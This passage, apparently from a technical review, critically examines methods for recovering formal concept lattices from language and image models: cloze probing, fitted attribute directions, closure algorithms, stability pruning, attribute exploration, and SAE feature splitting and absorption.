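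For diseases, the general BERT models scored 0.1 or less. BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text, scored 0.611, compared with 0.345 for the distance baseline in the same model. The patterns were the same and only the model changed, so this is useful evidence that the table reflects what a model has learned. Scores were also higher for common diseases than for rare ones.

The animal results are again unconvincing. The standard BERT had an F1 of 0.643, but if the concepts are single behaviours, predicting every behaviour for every animal would score 0.57. Average precision, which needs no threshold, was at most 0.417 for any model. A random ranking would get about 0.40, because 40.3% of the cells have crosses.

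### A concept without a name

Xiong and Staab point out a concept, "German and French speaking regions", that appeared in the region–language lattice although no one had defined it. It includes Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. The European Union, which was also one of the objects, sits below it because the EU's official languages include German, French and many more. In a lattice, "below" only means having at least the same attributes, so a union of countries can lie below a concept that contains some of its own members.

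The concept is the meet of two columns that people supplied, "German" and "French". Any table with the right crosses for Belgium and Luxembourg would contain it, whether the crosses came from BERT or a reference book. The example shows that FCA can produce combinations missing from a fixed hierarchy such as WordNet, but not that BERT uses this combination.

To get closer to concepts that nobody chose, the attributes would also have to come from the model. The paper suggests having BERT fill in an animal, then a behaviour for that animal, then an animal for that behaviour, and collecting the pairs along the way. This remains a proposal, since all the reported scores come from prepared lists.

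The paper's larger claim is that training a model to predict hidden words amounts to doing FCA implicitly. It argues that although the word "raptor" is rare, sentences about flying and hunting are common, so a model could group eagles with owls by their attributes without reading a definition. The paper then proves that, in an idealised text where every sentence pairs an object with an attribute it really has, counting the pairs in enough sentences recovers the true table.

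That is a plausible explanation of where the information comes from, but the proof is about counting, not BERT. Real text also contains sentences like "penguins cannot fly", from which a counting rule would give penguins a cross for flying. A second result concerns hidden influences Z on the words in the blanks, such as the topic of the text. Ignoring Z can inflate the measured dependence between object and attribute by at most 2H(Z|b), where H(Z|b) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the pattern b is known. So a pattern that leaves little uncertainty about Z gives a more trustworthy table. Neither result covers closure, the step that turns a table into a lattice. The researcher computes it afterwards, and nothing in the experiments suggests that BERT does it too.

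### Answers and geometry

This method uses only a model's output probabilities, so two networks that gave the same probabilities would have the same lattice, even if their hidden vectors were arranged differently. This is an advantage for someone who only wants to know a model's predictions about penguins, because they don't have to choose a layer or fit a direction. But the method can't show whether a conceptual manifold in the network has an order.

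The method also handles only one relation per table, so a lattice of pizzas by both toppings and sauces would require extending it. Most current language models predict only the next word, so the method works with them only if the blank comes at the end of the sentence. This would rule out "___ is the official language of Belgium".

### Fitting a direction to each attribute

Xiong's 2026 paper studies hidden vectors in three open models that predict the next word: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. It uses GPT-4o's table of WordNet terms, which has about 2.7 million cells across five domains, as the standard of comparison.

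Each object gets one point. The model is given the object's name without a surrounding sentence, and the last layer's vectors are averaged over the name's tokens. If WordNet lists synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian", their vectors are averaged as well. This evens out differences in phrasing but doesn't remove ambiguity. The string "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the club, and only the synonym "chiropteran" moves the average towards the animal.

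The direction for an attribute comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups of points:

d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average points of the objects with and without the attribute. Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, which measure how widely each group spreads in every direction. λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The calculation gives less weight to directions in which the groups are widely spread.

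An invented example in two dimensions shows the difference this makes. Let the fliers average (4, 3) and the non-fliers (2, 2), with a standard deviation in both groups of about 1.4 on the first coordinate and 0.5 on the second. The averages differ by (2, 1), but the formula gives d = (0.5, 2), which puts four times as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first. Projected onto d, the averages are 8 and 5, and the threshold τ is the midpoint, 6.5. An animal at (5, 1.5) scores 5.5 and counts as a non-flier. With the plain difference (2, 1) as the direction, it would score 11.5 against a threshold of 8.5 and count as a flier. The fitted direction is more reliable here because, on the second coordinate, the animal is three standard deviations from the fliers' average and only one from the non-fliers'.

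Xiong's formula computes fuzzy memberships from these directions and thresholds, and a cut-off on the memberships gives the crosses. Xiong also shows that if some point c satisfies c · d = τ for every attribute, we can subtract c from all the object vectors and set every threshold to zero. For directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) with thresholds 2 and 3, that point is (2, 1). Such a point always exists when the directions are linearly independent.

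Xiong's appendix acknowledges that the existence theorem is a standard FCA result once the crosses are fixed.

### How much of the table comes back

The first experiment compares the crosses from the fitted directions with GPT-4o's. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, alongside a random baseline and one that uses only the groups' average points:

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Random | Averages | Fitted directions |
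|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The fitted directions beat both baselines in all five domains for all three models. Gemma-7B did slightly better on animals and plants, scoring 83.2 on each, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse. The scores appear to average two F1 scores, one for having an attribute and one for lacking it, which would explain why random answers score near 50.

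Abstract domains were harder. Xiong conjectures that attributes like habitat and movement are more directly encoded than the situational attributes of events. Larger Llama models, up to 70 billion parameters, narrowed the gap, because size helped a little with animals, plants and food and considerably more with events and cognition. GPT-4o's labels may also be less reliable for abstract terms, in which case a model would be scored as wrong for disagreeing with an incorrect label. The number of examples can't fully explain the gap, because food and cognition have about the same number of objects.

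A direction needs to work on terms that were not used to fit it. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and there are only 1,009 events. With fewer points than coordinates, a flat boundary can almost always separate the points perfectly, whatever their labels. Xiong fits the directions on a training set but gives no details of how the terms were divided. If "poodle" is in the training set and "spaniel" is in the test set, the direction can succeed on "spaniel" because it resembles "poodle".

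As with the planes and shiny tubes, a good direction for "has fur" might be a direction for mammals, and only exceptions such as whales could separate the two. Xiong finds that related attributes have related directions, with "eat grasses" close to "eat plants" and "swim in the water" close to "live in sea". That is sensible, but it means many of the hundred animal attributes partly overlap. The baselines also don't include an untrained network or a set of meaningless attributes, the kind of control that Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied to Park and colleagues' geometry.

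The scores support the claim that one flat boundary per attribute can recover much of an ordinary person's table of animals from a language model's hidden vectors. I would not have been surprised by a lower score for "is active at dawn and dusk".

Even if most cells in the table are correct, most of the lattice can be wrong. Suppose 95% of the cells were correct and the errors were independent. A row of 100 attributes would have no errors with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so only about 43 of the 7,342 animals would have the right row. Fitting each direction separately also doesn't ensure that implications between attributes hold in the recovered table. For example, everything that eats grass eats plants, but if the boundaries for these two attributes are at slightly different angles, an animal could be classified as eating grass but not plants. None of the reported experiments computes the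 formal concepts of the recovered table, so it is unknown how much these errors affect the lattice.

### Scoring which concept falls under which

For the order, Xiong uses a graded score in place of the crosses. Each term C gets a profile π_C, a list with one number per attribute, which is the projection of its vector onto that attribute's direction. Xiong then rescales every profile to length 1, so that its squared entries add up to 1. The degree to which A falls under B is

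Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σₘ φ(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σₘ φ(π_B(m))

where φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) and σ is the same function as in the formula for fuzzy membership. The factor σ(π_A(m)) estimates whether A has attribute m, and φ(π_B(m)) gives more weight to the attributes that are prominent in B.

Xiong's example of a bird's attributes is that it can fly, has feathers and lays eggs. If "bird" and "penguin" are both rows of the table and "bird" has a cross for flying, "penguin" cannot lie below "bird" because it lacks that attribute. A graded score is useful here because it can allow for one missing attribute out of three.

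Rescaling the profiles to length 1 spoils this. No entry can then exceed 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so no term can fall under itself to a degree above 0.73. The actual maximum is much lower because the length is shared among at least 60 attributes. With the 100 animal attributes, every possible score lies between about 0.475 and 0.525.

A narrow range would be harmless if the scores within it came in the right order, but they need not. Take an invented animal A with 50 entries of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1, and compare three animals with it:

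| Animal | Attributes on which it agrees with A | Score for falling under A | Score if all profiles are multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 100 | 0.502 | 1.00 |
| The exact opposite of A | 0 | 0.498 | 0.00 |
| An unrelated animal with 60 positive entries | 50 | 0.505 | 0.60 |

The unrelated animal falls under A to a higher degree than A does. For entries this small, φ gives every attribute nearly the same weight (between 0.64 and 0.74), so the score is close to a plain average over the first animal's attributes and depends little on the second animal. Multiplying the profiles by a large number before applying the formula restores the expected order, as the last column shows.

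If the software follows the published formula, the results on order need a cautious reading. They come from comparing the scores with WordNet's hierarchy. For Llama-3.1-8B the F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Domain | Random | Averages | Fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
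| Cognition | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

The fitted directions beat the averages in 14 of the 15 combinations of three models and five domains. The paper describes this advantage as consistent, but Mistral-7B on plants is an exception, with 57.1 for the fitted directions and 60.5 for the averages.

The random result for food has a precision of 25%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 33.3%. Giving the same answer to every pair would produce exactly these scores if half the pairs were true and the scores for "yes" and "no" were averaged. So the food test, at least, seems to have had equal numbers of true and false pairs. Xiong doesn't explain how the false pairs were chosen or what score counted as a "yes".

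Both choices could change what the results mean. If many of the false pairs were reversed true pairs, such as "bird falls under eagle", a score that depended almost entirely on the first term could still do well, because narrower terms tend to have more attributes. If they were random pairs, such as "trout falls under eagle", rejecting them would be easier than telling an eagle from a hawk. Balanced pairs also make a method look better at recovering a whole hierarchy than it is. The 7,342 animals form about 54 million ordered pairs, nearly all of them false, so a rule that wrongly accepted a fifth of the false pairs would add almost 11 million incorrect relations.

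Still, the 14 wins are unlikely to be luck. They indicate that the fitted directions carry some information related to WordNet's order that the average points miss. This is weaker than recovering a partial order, which would also require the accepted relations to be transitive. For example, if the eagle falls under "bird" and "bird" under "animal", the eagle must fall under "animal". The experiments don't check that. It would also help to know how well GPT-4o's table reproduces WordNet's hierarchy, because errors in the table would limit any method that learns from it.

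### Meets and joins the wrong way round

The paper gives two rules for combining concepts, and they conflict. Its definition of the meet follows FCA: take the attributes of both concepts together and keep the region where all of them hold. For profiles, however, it takes the smaller of the two values on each attribute for the meet and the larger for the join. Two invented profiles, before rescaling, show the problem:

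| | striped | tame |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | −1 |
| Horse | −1 | 2 |
| Minimum, the paper's rule for the meet | −1 | −1 |
| Maximum, the paper's rule for the join | 2 | 2 |

By the definition, the meet of zebra and horse must be both striped and tame. The minimum describes something that is neither striped nor tame, while the maximum describes something that is both, as the meet should be. Rescaling changes the sizes of the numbers but not their signs.

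The confusion probably comes from fuzzy set theory, where the minimum does represent an intersection. An object's degree of membership in the intersection of two sets is the smaller of its degrees of membership in each. But a profile lists a concept's attributes, and in a concept lattice narrower concepts have fewer objects and more attributes, so the two rules should be swapped.

Xiong's preprint and the ICLR conference version print the same pair of rules, so the conflict is not a typesetting error in one of them. Whether it affected the results depends on how the software applies the rules. The published examples don't look like they came from the printed rules, because the joins are mostly broad terms, such as "predator" and "animal" for dog and wolf, while the maximum should favour narrow ones. The software may apply the rules the other way round, or the inclusion scores may vary so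 little that other differences decided the ranking.

The conflict would matter for one of the uses Xiong proposes, steering a model's output by moving its hidden vector towards the meet of two attributes. Someone who used the printed rule to get text about an animal that is both striped and tame would push the model away from both attributes.

### Horses that are also zebras

Apart from the occasional hybrid, nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so their meet should be empty. The ten terms Xiong reports for it are horse, pony, stallion, mare, foal, filly, mustang, gelding, thoroughbred and colt, even though a pony, for example, is not a zebra. The meet of dog and wolf consists of dogs, and the meet of eagle and falcon includes hawks, ospreys and condors, which are neither eagles nor falcons. These lists look like the nearest neighbours of one or both inputs.

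The paper presents them as refined intersections. It also reports a larger test on 200 pairs from each domain. Each pair had to share at least one ancestor and one descendant in WordNet, and the software ranked all candidate terms by how closely they matched the pair's meet or join. The method ranked the correct terms higher than both baselines did, and the gains were largest in the physical domains.

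The condition on the pairs probably makes this test easier than it sounds. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one of them lies above the other. WordNet's animals are nearly a tree. Xiong reports 7,473 hypernyms for 7,342 objects, and if the first figure counts links from a term to its parents, that is only about 130 more links than a tree would have. Most eligible pairs would then resemble "bird" and "eagle", whose meet is "eagle" and whose join is "bird", while pairs like "horse" and "zebra" would be excluded.

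The paper also takes the "lowest shared descendants" of two concepts as the correct meets, but the meet in a lattice is the highest concept below both. The meet of "animal" and "bird" is "bird", whereas their lowest shared descendant would be some particular species or breed. This may be loose wording, but the difference determines which answers count as correct.

A meet can be found more directly from the recovered table. One collects the crosses of "horse" and the crosses of "zebra" and looks for rows that have all of them. If there are none, the extent is empty, which is correct for horse and zebra. A ranking of candidates can't produce an empty extent, because some term always comes first.

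## Computing, pruning and naming the lattice

Finding the meet of "horse" and "zebra" in a finished table takes one closure, but finding every formal concept takes many more. Closing every set of objects quickly becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. AwA2's 50 animal classes have about 10¹⁵ subsets, although the table has only 64,315 concepts.

### From one closed set to the next

Ganter's NextClosure algorithm avoids most of this work by generating the closed sets in a fixed order. Write each set of attributes from the four-animal table as four binary digits, in the order flies, feathered, swims, mammal, so that 0110 means {feathered, swims}. The algorithm finds the intents in increasing numerical order. *LinCbO* (2020), a paper on a related algorithm, describes each step as adding one to the binary number and closing the result. In full, the steps are:

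1. Start with the closure of the empty set.
2. Go through the attributes from right to left. If the current set contains the attribute, remove it and move on. If not, add it and close the result.
3. Accept the closed set if closing added nothing to the left of the attribute just added. Otherwise undo the addition and try the next attribute to the left.
4. Return to step 2 with the accepted set, and stop on reaching the set of all attributes.

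No attribute belongs to all four animals, so the run starts at 0000:

| Current set | Attribute added | Closure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | mammal | 0001 | accept |
| 0001 | swims, after removing mammal | 0010 | accept |
| 0010 | mammal | 0011 | accept |
| 0011 | feathered, after removing the other two | 0100 | accept |
| 0100 | mammal | 1111 | reject |
| 0100 | swims | 0110 | accept |

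No animal in the table is a feathered mammal, so the closure is the full set of attributes. The algorithm rejects it because it adds "flies" and "swims", which are to the left of "mammal", and accepting it would skip the concepts in between. The remaining intents are 1000, 1001, 1100 and 1111, bringing the total to ten. The extent of each intent is the set of animals that have all its attributes. The run takes 14 closures, hardly fewer than the 16 needed to close every subset, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the table.

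Close-by-One, another standard algorithm, uses the same test but adds attributes along the branches of a tree. According to the textbook *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019), later algorithms such as AddIntent and In-Close are often faster in practice but no better in the worst case. Ignatov gives a version of NextClosure that works on sets of objects and finds each next concept in time at most proportional to |G|²|M|. That is manageable for most tables, so the main difficulty is the number of concepts.

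### A million concepts from twenty attributes

A contranominal scale reaches the upper limit of 2ⁿ concepts. It is a table of n objects and n attributes in which each object lacks exactly one attribute, a different one for each object. For any set B of attributes, the objects that have all of B are those whose missing attribute is outside B. Each attribute outside B is missing from one of these objects, so the attributes they all share are exactly those in B. Every set of attributes is therefore an intent. A table with 20 objects and 20 attributes has only 400 cells but gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 concepts.

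Real tables contain smaller patterns of this kind. Dürrschnabel, Koyda and Stumme (2021), in *Attribute Selection using Contranominal Scales*, found about 10¹⁹ of them in Mushroom, a standard dataset with 8,124 objects and 119 attributes. The largest had only ten objects and ten attributes. The dataset's lattice had 238,710 concepts.

Noise can create the same pattern. Suppose that 20 pictures of tigers really have all of 20 attributes, which gives a single concept. If each picture falls just short of the threshold on a different attribute, only 5% of the cells are wrong, but the number of concepts rises from one to 1,048,576. Errors are rarely spread so evenly. If each cross instead goes missing independently with a probability of 5%, Sakurai's formula for random tables gives about 1,500 concepts on average. Network activations are prone to such errors because each attribute has its own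 boundary, and an object close to several boundaries can land on the wrong side of any of them.

### Removing columns and rare concepts

The safest remedy is to merge objects with identical rows and attributes with identical columns. A column that matches a combination of others can also be dropped. For example, a "bird of prey" column in the four-animal table would be redundant, because it would have a cross only for the eagle, which is already the only animal that both flies and has feathers. Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, point out that these steps don't change the structure of the lattice. They speed up the computation but leave just as many concepts to read, and they can discard useful labels, such as "bird of prey" for the eagle's concept.

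Removing other columns does shrink the lattice. Dürrschnabel and colleagues score each attribute by how much it contributes to contranominal scales and keep the half with the lowest scores. The Mushroom dataset's lattice then has 426 concepts, compared with an average of 8,563 when a random half of the attributes is kept. Every rule that holds among the remaining attributes also held in the full table, because all the objects remain, including any counterexamples. Removing objects can remove counterexamples and so introduce false rules. But the method uses only the pattern of crosses in the table, so it could discard the attributes a network relies on most.

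The choice of scale also affects the number of concepts. A well-known table of 101 zoo animals has 357 concepts in Kwuida and Ignatov's version and 4,579 in that of Dürrschnabel and colleagues. The latter version has 43 columns, probably because each yes-or-no trait also has a column for its opposite.

An iceberg lattice keeps only the concepts whose extents contain at least a chosen number of objects. The computation can start at the top and stop descending wherever a concept is too small, because every concept below it is also too small. With a minimum of two animals, the four-animal lattice keeps the top concept and the concepts for the four single attributes, but loses those for the individual animals. This pruning can remove rare concepts that a safety assessor may want to find. A large extent also does not guarantee that a concept is real. In the example of 20 tiger pictures with one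 error each, a minimum of 18 pictures still leaves 211 concepts, 210 of which come from errors.

### Stability

Stability measures how much a concept depends on particular objects. For a concept with extent A and intent B, it is

σ(A, B) = |{C ⊆ A : C′ = B}| / 2^|A|

This is the probability that the intent stays the same if each object in the extent has an even chance of being deleted. Suppose ten birds should all have exactly two attributes, "flies" and "feathered", but one has lost its cross for "flies" by mistake. The table also contains bats, which fly but have no feathers. There are now two bird concepts:

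| Intent | Extent | Subsets with this intent | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| flies, feathered | 9 birds | 511 of 512 | 0.998 |
| feathered | 10 birds | 512 of 1,024 | 0.5 |

Any nonempty group of the nine intact birds shares both attributes. Only subsets that include the damaged bird produce the second concept, and half of the subsets leave that bird out. An iceberg lattice would favor the second concept because it has more objects, but stability correctly ranks it lower.

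Computing stability exactly can take a very long time, but there is a quick upper limit. In *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (Kuznetsov and Makhalova, 2016), it amounts to

σ(A, B) ≤ 1 − 2^(−Δ)

where Δ is the smallest number of objects that the extent loses in one step down the lattice. The ten-bird concept loses only one, so its stability can't exceed 0.5.

Kuznetsov and Makhalova also tested how well various measures identified the original concepts after random errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, quick estimates of stability scored above 0.7, but their scores fell as errors increased, because they rely on neighbouring concepts, more of which were then spurious. Exact stability, and variants with other deletion probabilities, gave the steadiest results. The five test tables had at most 14 attributes, so the results may not hold for a table of thousands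 of neurons.

Stability is also biased against small concepts. Unless the intent contains every attribute, the empty subset doesn't count, so a concept with one object can score at most 0.5. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore removes almost every concept with fewer than four objects. High stability also doesn't rule out systematic errors. If a direction for "has fur" really detects mammals, it gives every whale the same wrong cross, and the resulting concept can be very stable.

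One can also delete attributes rather than objects, which is useful when the columns are neurons that may be unreliable. In Kwuida and Ignatov's zoo table, the 20 birds share six attributes: feathers, eggs, a backbone, breathing, two legs and a tail. Of the 64 subsets of these attributes, 40 pick out exactly these 20 birds, which gives a score of 0.625. These are the 32 subsets with feathers and the eight without feathers that contain both eggs and two legs, so the concept would remain if the feathers column were deleted.

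### Rules and the canonical basis

A lattice that is too large to read may still have a manageable set of implications. An implication X → Y means that every object with all the attributes in X also has all those in Y. The canonical basis, or Duquenne–Guigues basis, is a smallest possible set of implications from which all the others follow. The basis for the Mushroom dataset has 2,323 implications, about a hundredth of the number of concepts, but in the worst case a basis can also grow exponentially.

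The basis for the four-animal table has two rules:

- {feathered, mammal} → {flies, swims}
- {flies, swims} → {feathered, mammal}

Both rules hold only because no animal in the table satisfies the left-hand side. No mammal has feathers, but many animals both fly and swim, and the table doesn't include them. In *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024), a guide to a program for FCA, a table of planets yields the rule that all medium-sized planets are far from the sun and have a moon, but only two planets support it. The basis doesn't record how many objects support a rule, so it helps to list that number next to each one.

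### Asking an expert

Attribute exploration uses these rules to find out what is missing from the table. The computer proposes a rule that holds so far, and an expert either confirms it for the whole domain or supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. For the four animals, it could go like this:

1. Do all feathered mammals fly and swim? The expert says yes, because there are none.
2. Do all animals that fly and swim have feathers and belong to the mammals? The expert says no and adds a duck, which flies, swims and has feathers.
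3. Do all animals that fly and swim have feathers? The expert says no again and adds a diving beetle.

The questions continue until the expert has confirmed a complete set of rules. If the attributes stay fixed and the expert makes no mistakes, the result is the canonical basis of the whole domain, even though the table contains only a few of its objects. The procedure also helps expose errors in existing rows. When asked to confirm the false rule "feathered things fly", which came from a badly chosen threshold, the expert would name the penguin as a counterexample, and checking its row would reveal a wrong cross.

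Because experts are expensive, Yang and Lee (2026) replaced them with three small language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*. The objects were rare diseases that affect coordination, and the attributes were symptoms such as tremor. Each run began with ten symptoms and no diseases. For every proposed rule, the model read short disease descriptions retrieved by a search and checked up to ten candidate counterexamples. If none was valid, the system accepted the rule. The system also added new symptoms over 20 rounds.

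Measured against a curated medical table, the models' crosses had F1 scores of 0.29 to 0.52, and their rules 0.22 to 0.30. Llama 3.2, which did best on the crosses, accepted 298 rules. Only 43 of them used symptoms from the reference table, and about seven of those were correct. Starting with 20 symptoms raised the F1 for rules to between 0.25 and 0.41. The scores were low partly because the short descriptions used as evidence leave out many symptoms that the curated table records.

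Attribute exploration works poorly with an unreliable expert, because one missed counterexample can let a false rule through. The system logs later contradictions but doesn't withdraw the rules. With 20 starting symptoms, the Llama run recorded 132 contradictions and accepted no corrections. A human expert can still use the log to find the disputed rules.

Yang and Lee also had GPT-4o-mini fill in all 19,520 cells of the full disease table, at a cost of 38 cents. The crosses had an F1 of only 0.31, yet 91% of the resulting rules were correct. That figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because a rule counts as correct if no disease in the reference table breaks it, so a rule passes automatically when no disease has all the symptoms on its left-hand side.

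These experiments test whether a model can describe diseases. Finding the rules that a model itself follows requires treating its answers as the truth. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT-family models, using sentences that combined gender, occupation, period and place. A network can classify a sentence but can't confirm that a whole set of rules is right, so they tested each set on a random batch of examples and used any failure as a counterexample. The network's answers may not fit any set of implications exactly, so the method looks for the strongest set that the answers never violate and returns its canonical basis. The rules revealed gender biases about occupations. A random batch can miss rare exceptions, so the rules are more reliable when the batch is larger.

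### Giving concepts names

The algorithms return each concept as a set of objects and a set of attributes, without a name. A concept can take the name of an attribute if it is the highest concept whose intent contains that attribute, or the name of an object if it is the lowest concept whose extent contains that object. *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) gives the example of a table of planets, where one concept can be called "large", "Jupiter" or "Saturn", while others have no such name. In AwA2, this method can name at most 135 concepts, one for each class and attribute.

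Names can also come from an existing taxonomy such as WordNet. This method compares the concept's extent with the members of each WordNet category and picks the closest match. If the extent is eagle, hawk, penguin and bat, the closest match may be "bird", which doesn't show that the extent includes a bat. Räz's objection to network dissection also applies here.

Language models can invent names more freely. In *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named 28 concepts from linked tables of pizzerias, pizzas and ingredients. They chose the same name for 16 concepts, and all five human judges accepted 11 of those names. No judge accepted "Full Service Pizzeria", which both models chose for another concept.

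Some of the names were misleading in ways that matter for networks too. One concept contained the pizzerias that serve at least one pizza with only vegan ingredients. Claude called it "Strict Vegan Pizzeria" in one run, although such a place could also serve ham. Another concept was empty because no ingredient met its requirements, which included being in season in spring, summer and autumn. Claude named it "All-Season Vegan Ingredient", and two of the judges accepted the name. ChatGPT tended to name concepts after their current members, as in "Spring Burrata Ingredient", which would stop fitting if someone added another vegetarian ingredient for spring.

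The judges' approval shows that a name reads well, but not whether it fits. In *Concept Induction Using LLMs*, Barua found that people preferred GPT-4's descriptions of image categories to those of a logic-based system, despite some limitations in analysing neuron activations.

A better check is whether people can use the label to predict which new images belong to the concept. They see only the label and the images, and their choices are compared with the images that have every attribute in the intent. Suppose the label is "bird", people choose 50 of 200 images, and the concept contains 40, of which they chose 36. The label then has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 72%. If the 14 extra images all show penguins and ostriches, "flying bird" would be a better label. The new images must include things unrelated to the label, or a mixed neuron like the one for tigers and cars would pass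 the test.

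## Finding an order without labelled attributes

A researcher without a list of attributes can take the units from the network itself and name them later. The units might be clusters of activations, groups of image regions or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The researcher must also order the units, which can be done with a tree, a lattice or a directed acyclic graph. In a directed acyclic graph, arrows link the units without forming loops. A unit can have several parents, but two units need not have a meet or a join.

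### Clusters of word vectors

Dalvi and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered the vectors that BERT computes for words in context. They used agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. They chose to keep 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid both clusters of more than 1,000 tokens and many clusters with fewer than five different words.

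*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) follows the same procedure and uses the clusters to explain a model's predictions. At each step, it merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres (Ward's criterion). By 2025, the method was a baseline for newer ones. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) ran it with 400 clusters and up to 20 occurrences of each word.

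Once two vectors share a cluster, no later step separates them. Any two clusters from a full run are therefore either nested or disjoint, and every cluster except the last has exactly one parent. The tree therefore can't contain groups that partly overlap, such as those in the table of eagle, penguin, bat and dolphin. If a cross counts as 1 and an empty cell as 0, the four animals lie at the corners of a square. The eagle is equally far from the penguin, which also has feathers, and from the bat, which also flies. The algorithm has to break the tie arbitrarily, so the tree contains either birds and mammals or fliers and swimmers, but never all four groups.

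Adding an empty cluster at the bottom turns the tree into a lattice, but not a useful one, because the meet of two clusters is either the smaller cluster or the empty one. Stopping at 1,000 clusters leaves only a flat set. A word such as "trump" can belong to several clusters because each occurrence has its own vector, but a single occurrence belongs to only one.

Clustering also returns a tree for any set of points, including random ones. A small pilot study in Bíla and Farkaš's *In Search of Meaning* illustrates how easy it is to overrate clusters. In every layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, classifiers recognised membership of discovered clusters more accurately than of four human-labelled concepts. Bíla and Farkaš point out that a cluster should be easy to separate because it consists of nearby points to begin with.

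### Influence between layers

For image networks, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, introduced a method in 2024 that links concepts in different layers. For a class such as tow trucks, it works in three steps:

1. Divide each picture into regions by clustering its activations in the last layer, then subdivide each region using the layer before, and so on.
2. Within each layer, cluster the regions from all the pictures. Each cluster centre counts as a concept.
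3. Find a direction for an earlier concept, as TCAV does, and test whether a small step along it brings the later concept's regions closer to their centre. The share of regions for which it does is the weight of the link.

In the tow-truck example, "wheel" and "asphalt" in one layer both contribute to "wheel on the road" in the next, but a wheel is not a kind of wheel on the road. The arrows show which concepts help to produce others, so "eagle" could contribute strongly to "tree branch" if the two often appeared together in the training data.

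The result is a directed acyclic graph, which may not be a lattice even if we read its arrows as an order. Suppose "wheel" and "asphalt" both contributed to "wheel on the road" and "parked car", and neither of those contributed to the other. Then "wheel" and "asphalt" would have two nearest common successors and no join.

Some evidence supports the graph as a record of influence, since suppressing the discovered concepts lowered the networks' accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. Kowal and colleagues also examined a tricycle that a network had classified as a rickshaw. They found that the network represented the wheels and handlebars as parts of a tricycle but the collapsible hood as part of a rickshaw. This helps explain the mistake, but an assessor who wants to know whether the network treats tricycles as vehicles needs inclusion relations between concepts.

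### Features that split

SAE features come closer to what FCA requires. Several can fire on the same input, so a table of inputs and features can place a concept under more than one parent. But training for sparsity affects which features exist and which inputs they fire on.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces a general feature with several specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one interpretable feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Unless another feature covers both groups, the lattice has no concept for "starts with L".

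FCA can't repair this, because intersecting columns produces only narrower concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes a related problem called feature composition, where an SAE learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". FCA could compute "red triangle" by intersecting columns for "red" and "triangle", but it can't recover "red" from a column for red triangles.

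### Features with holes

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature remains, but with exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and had absorbed the information about the first letter. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but this effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction.

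The sparsity penalty causes this. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so the activation for "short" is p + c. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction activates both at 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along (p + c)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with a total of √2, about 1.41. An SAE can reduce its total activation this way whenever a specific feature always occurs with a general one, as a hierarchy requires. In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but developed a hole when one occurred only with another.

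To see what a hole does to the order, suppose a dataset has 100 tokens that start with S, ten of which are variants of "short". The numbers are invented:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of "starts with S" | 100 tokens | 90 tokens |
| Extent of "short" | 10 of those 100 | the other 10 |
| Their meet | "short" | empty |
| Their join | "starts with S" | the top concept, if they share no other feature |

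The parent and child are now siblings. The rule "short tokens start with S" has been replaced by the implication that no token has both features. Pruning by stability would not catch the mistake, since the damaged concept is almost as stable with 90 tokens as it would be with 100.

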